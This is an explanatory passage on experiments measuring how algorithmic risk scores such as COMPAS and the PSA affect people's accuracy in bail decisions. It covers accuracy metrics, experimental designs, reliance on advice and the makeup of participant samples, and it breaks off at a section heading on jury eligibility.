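# Experiments on how machine advice affects human accuracy in bail and similar criminal-justice decisions

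## What does a bail decision require, and what does the machine predict?

Machine advice in criminal justice is a computed prediction or recommendation about a defendant, which a person reads before making the final judgement. Courts in the United States use it mostly at the first hearing after an arrest, where a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail, and at sentencing (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, cite a survey in which about two thirds of the counties reported using a risk tool before trial. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the advice makes people's judgements more accurate. Most ask laypeople to judge past cases with a known outcome, while a few randomise whether working judges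 receive the advice.

### The bail hearing

A bail decision is the choice to release a defendant before trial, with or without conditions such as money bail, or to detain them. It comes early in a case. An arrested person has a right to a judicial finding within 48 hours on whether there is probable cause to believe they committed a crime, and many places make that finding at the bail hearing. Stevenson and Mayson (2017), in *Pretrial Detention and Bail*, describe hearings that commonly last a few minutes, often over a video link and without a defence lawyer. The presiding official may be a magistrate with no legal training. Baughman, in *The Bail Book*, adds that the decision does not require evidence.

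The United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) lists the options for federal courts. The official must release the defendant on a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment up front, unless such release will not reasonably assure the defendant's appearance in court or will endanger someone. In that case, the official must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure appearance and safety, such as a curfew, regular reporting to an agency or a bail bond. Detention until trial requires a hearing and a finding that no conditions would suffice. If the reason for detention is danger to others, clear and convincing evidence must support the facts behind that finding. The official can also hold a defendant for up to ten days if another authority may want to take the defendant into custody.

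Bail law has two main aims, securing attendance at court and preventing new crime, but it also has a strong presumption against detention before trial, which the Supreme Court has called a "carefully limited exception". State laws vary in how they combine the aims. Imai and colleagues cite New York's statute as one under which judges weigh only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear, while Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider the risk of new crime as well. Statutes usually list factors to consider, such as the charge, the criminal record, employment and family ties, but Stevenson and Mayson find that the statutes offer little guidance on how to weigh them.

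In state courts, the usual condition of release is money. A defendant who cannot raise the sum stays in jail even though the judge has formally allowed release. Stevenson and Mayson report that nine in ten felony defendants in jail before trial in 2009 had a bail amount and would have been released if they had posted it. In Philadelphia between 2008 and 2013, 40% of defendants with bail of only $500 remained in jail.

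### What COMPAS and the PSA take in and put out

Two tools recur throughout the experiments. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based pretrial tool, and its inputs come almost entirely from court records. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors:

- age at the current arrest;
- whether the current offence is violent;
- whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest;
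- prior misdemeanour convictions;
- prior felony convictions;
- prior violent convictions;
- missed court dates in the past two years;
- older missed court dates;
- any earlier sentence to incarceration.

The tool does not use race or gender. It produces three results, each from a different subset of the factors with different points: a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. In its rules for users, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids courts from combining the three into one score.

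COMPAS is a commercial package from the company Northpointe, now Equivant. It contains dozens of scales, including ones for general recidivism (a new offence after release), violent recidivism and pretrial release. Many of the lay experiments use cases from its Florida records. Stanford Law School (2019) documents one version of the pretrial scale, which has eight inputs. Several resemble those of the PSA, such as pending charges and missed court dates. The scale also uses history of drug abuse, employment status and length of residence in the community, and two of these items require an interview. The software multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number from 1 to 10 and a label of low, medium or high. The company discloses the weights only to licensed users and stakeholders. The scale counts either a failure to appear or a new felony arrest as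 a failure, whereas the PSA treats missed hearings and new arrests separately.

In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe explains that a COMPAS score is a decile rank within a comparison group of other offenders. A defendant with a 4 falls in the fourth-lowest tenth of that group, which does not mean a 40% chance of reoffending. If the comparison group is very violent, a low rank on the violence scale does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

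It helps to distinguish a score, a prediction and a recommendation. A score places the defendant on a scale. A prediction concerns an outcome, and can be a probability, such as a 35% chance of a new arrest, or a flat statement that the person will reoffend. Turning the probability into a flat statement requires a cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, argue that choosing the cut-off is a normative decision, because it settles how many mistakes of each kind to accept. A recommendation concerns an action, such as release on a signature. With the PSA, it comes from a separate local policy that matches scores to release conditions, so two counties can give different advice about defendants with identical scores. In the trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received the scores and the recommendation on the same printout, so the trial tested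 the scores and the local policy together.

### Measuring whether a prediction was right

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no prediction about whether each of 100 released defendants will reoffend, and the court later learns which of them did.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted reoffending | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Tool predicted no reoffending | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

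Accuracy is the share of predictions that were right, here 18 plus 49 out of 100, or 67%. The base rate is the share of defendants who reoffended, here 30%. A false positive is a prediction of reoffending for a defendant who did not reoffend. There are 21 among the 70 who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. A false negative is a prediction of no reoffending for a defendant who reoffended. There are 12 among the 30 who reoffended, a false negative rate of 40%.

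A rule that predicts "no reoffending" for every defendant, using no information about them, would be correct for 70 defendants and wrong for 30. Its accuracy would be 70%, three points higher than the tool's, only because most people in the set did not reoffend. Its false positive rate would be zero and its false negative rate would be 100%.

Among the 1,891 Dane County cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, 29.4% of defendants failed to appear, 27.7% engaged in new criminal activity and 5.7% in new violent activity. Always predicting "no" would be right about new crime in 72% of those cases and about violent crime in 94%. The share of released people whom police rearrest for a violent crime is often even lower, typically from under 1% to 3% according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. An accuracy figure therefore means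 little without the base rate. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although one may keep a harmless person in jail and the other may release someone who goes on to hurt another person.

Moving the cut-off so that the tool calls more people risky reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the cut-off generally use the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool ranked a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended as riskier than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The invented table contains 30 times 70, or 2,100, such pairs. The tool ranked the reoffender higher in 882 of them, tied the two in 966, and ranked the reoffender lower in 252. The AUC is therefore (882 + 483) / 2,100, or 0.65.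 The "always no" rule ties every pair, so its AUC is 0.5, which shows that it ranks defendants no better than chance. Its accuracy did not show this.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. If a tool doubled every probability it reported, and none went past 100%, its AUC would stay the same. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often people reoffend. Among people given a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% should reoffend. In the table, 18 of the 39 people in the top row reoffended (46%), as did 12 of the 61 in the second row (20%). A tool that gave those two percentages to the two groups would be well calibrated on this set. A tool that gave all 100 people a 30% chance would also be well calibrated, but it would be useless for telling them apart. Evaluating a tool therefore requires both measures, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation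 studies report calibration.

### How well the tools predict

The systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues covered 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values in it ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. They also cite a review of sentencing tools in which the values ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The invented tool above, with an AUC of 0.65, would be near the bottom of the pretrial range.

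People describe these numbers differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the predictive validity they found typically "good to excellent", while in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* Northpointe calls values of 0.65 to 0.69 modest to moderate and 0.70 to 0.75 moderate to strong. Counting correctly ordered pairs is more informative than these labels. Even at 0.73, the tool gets the order wrong in about 27 of every 100 random pairs, counting ties as half. That is much better than chance, but it leaves many errors that a person with extra information might correct, or that a person might accept on trust.

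Some published values also overstate how well the tool predicts, because developers calculated them on the same data they used to build it. For the eight-input COMPAS pretrial scale, Stanford Law School reports an AUC of 0.694 on the original data and 0.673 after a statistical correction for this. Equivant knew of no published study that had tested the scale on new data. The scale's developers built it using data on 2,831 felony defendants from one Michigan county and cautioned that the results might not apply elsewhere.

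### What the records leave out

All of those 2,831 defendants were released at some point before trial. The sample had to be limited to such people, since someone in jail has no chance to miss a hearing or commit a burglary. Researchers observe outcomes only for defendants who were released, which is known as the problem of selective labels. If the invented court had also detained 25 people, nobody could know which column of the table they belonged in.

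Detained defendants may differ from released ones with the same age and record, because judges see things that the data do not contain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If judges detain the people who look worse in such respects, and are right to, researchers who assume that both groups would behave alike will underestimate the misconduct that detained defendants would have committed if released. Where courts assign cases at random to judges of differing leniency, researchers can partly correct for this by using the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released but strict judges would have detained. They have no direct evidence for defendants whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail, and must rely on assumptions about them.

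An experiment with past cases can avoid the gap by using only released defendants. But its participants then never see the people whom judges considered too dangerous or too likely to flee, so it measures accuracy only on the defendants whom judges released.

The ground truth against which researchers score a prediction is usually a recorded new arrest or conviction. These records miss the many crimes that never come to official notice, and how many they miss depends partly on how heavily police patrol an area. If a defendant commits an offence that nobody reports, a prediction of "no reoffending" is scored as correct. Police can also arrest someone who did nothing. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that any assessment built on official records will carry some bias, and they recommend also checking tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reports. They add that judges without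 a tool rely on the same records.

Missed hearings are easier to record reliably, because the court observes them directly, but they fit the legal aim less well. Stevenson and Mayson stress that the tools predict nonappearance and arrest rather than flight and crime. A defendant who forgets a court date and one who leaves the state both count as failing to appear, though a text reminder might have been enough to bring the first to court.

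A bail decision concerns the months before the case ends, but many experiments measure recidivism over a fixed period that may continue after that. The results still show how well people forecast reoffending, but Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that a test of a pretrial tool should not count crimes committed after the case has closed.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions in this literature: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people who have the tool decide better than people who do not. The AUC values above bear on the first question. Results on the second, which depends on how accurate people are without the tool, are mixed.

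If Y is the outcome and X is the recorded facts, the tool's prediction is a function of those facts, f(X). A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that only the judge can see and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. The first question is how closely f(X) matches Y. The second is whether f(X) or g(X, U, ε) is closer to Y. The third is how people's decisions after seeing f(X) differ from their decisions without it.

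The experiments on machine advice address the third question, which the answers to the first two do not settle. A tool can predict better than judges and still have no effect because they disregard it. It can make their judgments worse if they follow it when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. A tool that does no better than people on average can still help them if it makes mistakes about different defendants and people can tell which ones.

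## How can an experiment measure the effect of advice on accuracy?

When a person sees a machine's prediction about a defendant and then judges the case correctly, the advice helped only if that person would have judged it wrongly without the prediction. The causal effect of advice on accuracy is the share of cases that people judge correctly with advice, minus the share of the same cases that the same people would have judged correctly without it. If the shares are 62% and 60%, the effect is two percentage points. Nobody can observe both shares, because a person who has seen the advice cannot then judge the same case as if they had not, so researchers need a substitute for the missing share.

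Courts that do not use a tool are a poor substitute for a control group. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, point out that they also differ from courts that do in their laws, judges, defendants and charges. A court may have adopted the tool because it already cared more about accuracy. Comparing one court before and after adoption has similar problems. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, note that in the studies with better results, the tool was often part of a wider reform. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Viljoen and colleagues, whose meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but who rated more than half of the studies as at serious risk of bias.

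In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide which people receive advice, or which cases come with it. The groups will still differ, for instance in education or attitudes to crime, but only by chance. These differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and researchers can calculate how large a gap in accuracy chance alone would plausibly produce. A larger gap is evidence that the advice caused it. The result is an average, so an effect of zero could mean that the advice changed nothing, or that it helped on some cases and did equal harm on others.

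### Building a bail task

Researchers start from the records of released defendants. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) used 300 defendants from a US Department of Justice dataset, and the outcome was whether the defendant broke the terms of release by missing court or committing a new crime. Fogliato and colleagues used 3,523 people sentenced by Pennsylvania courts, and the outcome was a new arrest within three years. Both teams took their cases from records that were not used to train the prediction model. Otherwise, the model would probably have made fewer mistakes in the experiment than on new defendants.

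Researchers then turn each record into a vignette, a short written description of the case. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues filled in a template with the defendant's sex and age, the charge, whether it was a misdemeanour or a felony, the number of earlier convictions and any juvenile charges. Fogliato and colleagues left out some of the tool's inputs to keep the text short, and found that models using only the remaining facts predicted about as well.

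A vignette leaves out the private information that a judge might gather in the courtroom. This could make advice look more useful than it would be in court, since the reader has little other information to weigh against it. A vignette could also make advice look less useful, because its writer has already picked out the facts that matter for prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that real judges have to find those facts among police reports, victim statements and other material.

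Researchers then choose whether to ask participants for a prediction or a decision. Deciding whether to release a defendant is closer to a judge's job, but the decision has no ground truth. Two people who agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending can still disagree about whether to release the defendant. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked for predictions because they did not know how their participants felt about crime and incarceration.

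A change in predictions may not carry over to decisions. In the Pennsylvania records, Fogliato and colleagues found that courts incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the rearrest rates were 47% and 45%. Risk of rearrest cannot explain that gap. These were sentencing decisions, where the seriousness of the offence matters more than it does at a bail hearing.

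An experiment can ask participants for a yes-or-no prediction or a probability. Fogliato and colleagues asked for both and found that counting every probability above 50% as a yes does not reproduce people's yes-or-no answers. When participants put the chance of rearrest below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest about a quarter of the time. Converting their probabilities would have changed accuracy little, from 57.6% to 59.2%, but it would have lowered the false positive rate from 49.2% to 40.8% and raised the false negative rate from 32% to 40.4%.

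The advice can also take different forms. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed participants a statement that the defendant would or would not reoffend, while Fogliato and colleagues showed only a probability. Fogliato and colleagues suspect this is one reason their participants often moved their probabilities towards the tool's but seldom changed a yes-or-no answer to match it. Some researchers simulate the advice instead of using a real tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of how people rely on AI, reports that about a third of the studies did this. Simulation lets researchers set the error rate, but the simulated advice may be wrong about different kinds of cases than a real tool would be.

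Finally, researchers must decide whether participants learn the outcome of each case as they go. Immediate feedback, which judges rarely get, can train participants at the task. Fogliato and colleagues gave feedback for the first 14 cases, before participants had seen any advice, and then stopped.

### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong. For probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not.

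Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose one participant gives a defendant an 80% chance of reoffending and another gives 60%. If the defendant reoffends, the participants score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the defendant does not, they score 0.64 and 0.36. The more confident participant therefore has the better Brier score in the first case and a much worse one in the second. With a cut-off of 50%, both forecasts count as "yes", so accuracy would not distinguish them.

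Squaring the distance also gives people a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks the risk is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%. If researchers used the plain distance instead, the same person could expect an error of 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so people would have a reason to exaggerate. Fogliato and colleagues based part of their participants' bonus on the Brier score and part on the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers.

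Noti and Chen report one minus the Brier score, so higher scores are better. Showing participants the algorithm's estimate for every case raised their average score from 0.719 to 0.770. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. In the full dataset, 29.8% of defendants broke their release terms. If the 300 cases had the same base rate, a participant who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.79, which is higher than the average with advice.

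### Comparing advice with no advice

In an update design, participants answer a case, see the advice and answer the same case again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a classic approach in research on human decisions with AI. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system, where "judge" means anyone who makes the final choice. Researchers compare each person's answers before and after the advice, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out, and they can see which answers changed.

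The weakness is that people look at the case a second time when they get the advice, so the advice may not be the only reason their answers change. They may reread the vignette and notice a conviction they had missed. They may also put less effort into the first answer if they know that another is coming. Fogliato and colleagues tried to prevent this by not telling participants that they would be paid only for their revised answers.

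If everyone in an update design sees advice, researchers cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of considering the case a second time. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% on the first answer to 64% on the second. The researchers could randomly assign another group to answer every case twice without advice. If that group's accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, the advice accounts for two of the four percentage points.

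Advice on earlier cases can also change participants' first answers on later ones. The algorithm in Noti and Chen's experiment never gave a defendant a risk of zero. Participants without advice gave that answer in 10.5% of their predictions, but those who saw advice on every case learned almost never to give it, even in their first answer, before they saw the advice on that case. Comparing their first and final answers would miss anything they had already learned from the algorithm. Noti and Chen could avoid this problem by using a separate no-advice group. However, that group answered each case only once, so the difference between 0.719 and 0.770 may still include some benefit from considering each case twice.

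A between-participants design can avoid both problems. Researchers randomly assign each person to judge with or without advice, and everyone judges each case once. But people vary in how well they predict, which makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose individual accuracy has a standard deviation of eight percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.6 points, so researchers could easily miss a real effect of two points. With 200 in each group, the standard error falls to 0.8. Researchers also cannot tell whose mind the advice changed, since a person who agrees with the machine may have thought the same without it.

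Asking for a first answer may itself change how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see the tool's estimate together with the vignette and others to answer first and then revise. Accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.6%, but the participants' probability estimates differed. Those who saw the tool's estimate at once ended an average of 16.1 points away from it, compared with 13.3 for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the opposite. Green and Chen had earlier found that answering first improved people's predictions. Everyone in this part of Fogliato and colleagues' experiment saw advice, so comparing the groups can measure the effect of its timing but not the effect of the advice itself.

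The last option is to randomise across cases, so that each person receives advice on some cases and not on others. Each person answers only once per case, and the design works even in a court with a single judge. In the Dane County trial of Imai and colleagues, one judge received the PSA only for even-numbered cases. Medical researchers use similar designs. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians judged four randomly chosen vignettes and received AI advice on three of them.

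Advice on one case may affect how a person judges another, which makes the effect of advice hard to measure. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that judges like to be consistent. A judge who receives scores for only half of the defendants might ignore them, or might work out their pattern and apply it to the other half. In one of their models, the judge follows the tool only once it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that gives advice on half of the cases will find no effect, even though the judge would always follow the tool if it gave advice on every case.

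A trial that gives advice on only some cases could also bias the result the other way, by overstating how closely people would follow advice they saw every day. Noti and Chen gave one group advice on randomly chosen cases, and the less often participants received it, the further they tended to move towards it when they did (a correlation of −0.29).

Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge's decisions depended on how many cases had come with a PSA on the previous hearing date. Across 274 dates, they found no significant evidence that they did. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too weak to detect such an effect, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The test can also detect only changes from one date to the next, so it would miss a judge's settled habit of ignoring the PSA because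 it came with half of the files.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the bias can be when people follow a tool more as they get used to it. If a tool is right 70% of the time and a person follows its right and wrong advice equally readily, agreeing with it in 10 more cases out of 100 makes seven more answers right and three more wrong, which raises accuracy by four points. If advice raises agreement by 10 points at first and by another 20 once the person has fully formed the habit of following the tool, advice on every case eventually raises accuracy by 12 points. In a trial that gives advice on a random half of the cases, the habit grows only half as strong, and the measured gain is 8 points.

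Their proposed remedy is to give some people advice throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop receiving it at staggered times. Researchers can then measure the effect of first exposure separately from the effect of habit. But in their simulation of a moderately strong habit, the staggered design had a smaller overall error than case-by-case randomisation only when there were more than about 830 decision-makers. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, had dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

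### Following advice and gaining from it

Reliance is how often or how far people move towards the advice, whether or not the advice is right. When the answers are probabilities, researchers commonly measure it as the change in a person's answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 60%, sees advice of 40% and moves to 50% has moved half of the way, so their reliance is 0.5.

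With yes-or-no answers in an update design, accuracy can change only through switches:

change in accuracy = (switches from wrong to right − switches from right to wrong) / number of judgements

In an invented experiment, 20 people each judge 50 cases, making 1,000 judgements. Their first answers are right 600 times, and the machine's advice is right 660 times. The first answer differs from the advice in 300 judgements, and in each of these either the person or the machine must be right.

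| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from the advice | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Person switched to the advice | 108 | 108 | 216 |
| Person kept the first answer | 72 | 12 | 84 |

People switched to the machine's answer in 216 of 300 disagreements, or 72%, which raised their agreement with it from 700 judgements to 916. But 108 switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 108 turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the change in accuracy was (108 − 108) / 1,000, or zero. Accuracy stayed at 60%, even though people relied heavily on a machine that was more accurate than they were.

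The problem is that participants in the invented experiment accepted 90% of the incorrect advice that contradicted them but 60% of the correct advice. If they had accepted 72% of both kinds, accuracy would have risen to about 64%. Following the machine every time would have given 66% accuracy. Switching only when its advice was correct would have given 78%, with less reliance on the machine (180 switches rather than 216).

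Noti and Chen re-examined an earlier pretrial experiment in which people made a forecast, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. People's first forecast was closer to the outcome than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions, and in about a third of those, people made their forecast worse after seeing the algorithm's. In Noti and Chen's own experiment, participants who received advice on random cases moved 77% of the way towards it on average, while those who received it on every case moved 32% of the way. The first group saw less advice and had the lower score, 0.755 compared with 0.770, so how strongly people responded to each piece of advice was a poor guide to how much they gained overall.

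A changed answer does not always mean that the person followed the advice. Fogliato and colleagues report that participants changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers after seeing the tool's estimate, but agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. These figures imply that roughly three in ten changes were from agreeing with the tool to disagreeing with it. Participants may have made some of these changes because they reconsidered the case. They may have made others because they interpreted the estimate differently from the researchers. A participant who sees a 45% risk may take it as a reason to predict a rearrest, while the researchers count it as a prediction of no rearrest.

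### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 observations

If 100 people each judge the same 50 cases, the researchers have 5,000 answers, but these aren't independent, because some answers help predict others. A participant who thinks that most defendants reoffend will tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Answers to the same case also resemble each other, because everyone reads the same vignette and sees the same advice. If the machine is wrong about a defendant most people were already unsure about, that one case can produce dozens of switches from right to wrong.

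Adding participants does not make up for having few cases. Suppose the effect of advice varies from case to case, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The average effect over 50 randomly chosen cases then has a standard error of about 14/√50, or two points, however many people judge them. With a million participants, researchers would know the effect on those 50 defendants almost exactly, but their estimate for defendants in general could easily be off by two points or more.

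The usual statistical remedy is to include random effects, which are terms in the model that treat the people or cases in an experiment as a sample from a larger population and allow each person or case to shift the answers up or down. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that only a model with random effects for the stimuli (here, the cases) supports claims about other stimuli. Including them can change a conclusion. In the 2019 bail experiment, which used 50 cases, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report one difference with *p* < .001 when the model had a random effect for participants only. When they added one for cases, the result was *p* = .089, above the conventional limit of .05.

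Studies differ in how they account for similarity among answers from the same person or about the same case. The sepsis study used random effects for both patient cases and respondents. Noti and Chen calculated their main uncertainty ranges from each participant's overall performance. This accounts for similarity among one person's answers but not among answers about the same case, even though 1,096 people shared 300 cases. Fogliato and colleagues treated nearly all answers as independent but set a strict significance threshold of .001. Each of their 3,521 defendants was judged about eight times on average, so no single case could have much influence on the result, but each participant contributed dozens of answers.

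Repeating an experiment with new participants but the same vignettes does not solve the problem. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should also use a new sample of stimuli, and often a larger one. This matters for bail experiments because many of them use the same Florida records. The Dane County trial, by contrast, covered many cases but only one judge, so even a precise estimate from it would not show how other judges respond to the same advice.

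## Who takes part, and why choose people eligible for jury service?

Most experiments on machine advice test people who have never made a bail decision. For their 2019 experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited Americans who had reported serving on a jury. How well the results apply to courts depends partly on how participants differ from judges and whether those differences affect how they use a prediction.

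### The argument for testing laypeople

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues write that they could not ethically study how judges decide real cases. They also argue against giving judges hypothetical cases, because judges' experience varies so much. Some judges see a computed risk score every day, others have never seen one, and some know a certain type of case well. They also come from communities with different attitudes to jailing people before trial. Any of these differences could affect their answers, so a gap between judges with and without advice might not be caused by the advice. With laypeople, the researchers were more confident that personal differences would be spread at random across conditions.

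Judges vary a great deal in how they rule on similar cases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed about 22,000 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Two rulings on similar cases were the same 76% of the time when one magistrate made both, compared with about 55% when different magistrates made them. The researchers used court data to identify similar cases, so some of the disagreement may reflect facts missing from the data.

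Giving everyone identical cases avoids that problem. For her doctoral thesis, *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way*, Dhami (2001) sent the same written cases to magistrates across England and Wales. In each of the 27 cases she analysed in detail, some magistrates departed from the most common decision, and in the most divisive case half the magistrates did. The median decision was conditional bail among magistrates from metropolitan courts and unconditional bail among those from provincial courts.

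However, these differences would not bias a randomised experiment, because judges who use a tool every day are as likely to be assigned to the group with advice as to the group without it. The main 2019 study also used an update design, in which differences between people matter less. The researchers could also have asked judges for predictions instead of release decisions, as they did with laypeople.

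Judges' varied backgrounds make comparisons between groups less precise. In their follow-up studies, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared groups of 20 people. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the difference in mean accuracy between two such groups has a standard error of 2.5 points. If judges vary more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error rises to 3.8. Researchers could recover some precision by randomising separately among judges who already use a tool and judges who do not. That would also show whether familiarity with a tool changes the effect of advice, which an experiment on laypeople cannot show.

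The practical reasons for choosing laypeople are stronger. Harris County is the third-largest urban county in the United States, yet Manchanda and colleagues' data included only 24 magistrates. Even if all 24 took part, an experiment with two groups would have only 12 people in each. Magistrates are also hard to reach. Their names were not public in England and Wales, so Dhami had to ask court managers to pass on her booklets. She sent out 270 and got 81 back complete, a 30% response rate that she considers high for a closed group.

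By contrast, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues obtained usable answers from 103 people online, who each judged 50 cases twice for £2, or about £200 in total. The Dane County trial randomised advice to a judge in real cases, which weakens the ethical objection, but such a trial needs a court's cooperation and takes far longer.

### Who may serve on a US jury

To be jury-eligible is to meet the legal conditions for jury service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands' *Juror Qualifications* sets out the conditions for federal juries. A juror must:

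- be a US citizen;
- be at least 18 years old;
- have lived mainly in the judicial district for one year;
- have adequate English;
- have no disqualifying mental or physical condition;
- face no current felony charges;
- have no felony conviction, unless their civil rights have been restored.

Even people who meet all seven conditions cannot serve if they are active-duty members of the armed forces, professional police officers or firefighters, or full-time public officers. Full-time judges are public officers, so these rules exclude most of the people whose decisions the experiments are meant to inform. States set their own conditions for juries in their courts.

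Most people eligible for jury service have never sat on a jury. In a 2012 national poll that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite, only 27% of respondents reported jury experience. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, courts select eligible citizens at random for possible service, and most district courts then excuse members of certain groups who ask, such as people over 70 and those who have sat on a federal jury in the past two years. Lawyers can also have some candidates removed before a trial starts.

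Recruiting volunteers who report past jury service does not ensure a representative sample of jurors either. The volunteers may differ from the people who sit on juries in age, education, race or other respects.

### The people recruited in 2019

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. For all three studies, they invited only users in the United States whose profiles said they had served on a jury. After removing people who failed either of two attention checks, they had 103 participants in the main study and 100 in each of the two follow-ups.

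At the end of each study, the researchers asked again about jury service. Only 74% of participants in the main study confirmed that they had served, along with 79% and 72% in the follow-ups, so about one in four contradicted their own profile. The researchers do not explain the mismatch. Some people may have counted being called to court as service in one answer but not the other, and some may have filled in their profile carelessly.

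Grgić-Hlača and colleagues state that they made sure participants were eligible for jury duty. Their evidence is the profile answer. Someone who actually served on a jury was very probably eligible at the time, because a court would have asked about the legal requirements. The evidence is much weaker for participants who did not confirm that they had served.

The researchers also published the make-up of each sample beside figures for the US population. The population figures for education and ethnicity come from the 2016 census, those for politics from the Pew Research Center, and the figure for jury service from the 2012 poll.

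| | Main study | Feedback study | Incentives study | US population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or above | 60% | 58% | 58% | 30% |
| Liberal | 54% | 50% | 47% | 33% |
| Moderate | 17% | 29% | 29% | 34% |
| Conservative | 26% | 17% | 16% | 29% |
| White | 82% | 68% | 68% | 61% |
| African American | 5% | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Asian | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
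| Reported jury service | 74% | 79% | 72% | 27% |

Participants were about twice as likely as the population to have a degree. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by two to one in the main study and by three to one in the follow-ups, although the two groups are nearly equal in the population. White people were overrepresented, especially in the main study, and Hispanic people were underrepresented in all three studies. Part of the Hispanic gap may arise because the census also counts children and non-citizens, who cannot serve on juries. Even so, the figures do not fit the researchers' description of their participants as "randomly drawn from the general population".

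A skewed sample can still give a sound estimate of how advice affects the people in it. That estimate would be wrong for other people only if advice affects them differently. Graduates might make better use of being told that the program is right for 68% of defendants, or liberals might be more willing to accept a prediction that someone will not reoffend. With about 100 people in each study, and only 16 or 17 conservatives in each follow-up, the samples are too small to test these possibilities well.

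In most online experiments, researchers recruit crowdworkers without asking about juries. These crowdworkers can include non-citizens and people with felony convictions, and few are likely to have sat on a jury. The 2019 filter changed that, but the samples still did not resemble the country's population. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that the skews in education and ethnicity match those in earlier studies of crowdworkers. They also report that their participants predicted about as accurately as the unfiltered crowdworkers Dressel and Farid tested on cases from the same set. This comparison gives no sign that jury experience makes people better forecasters.

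### What jury eligibility adds

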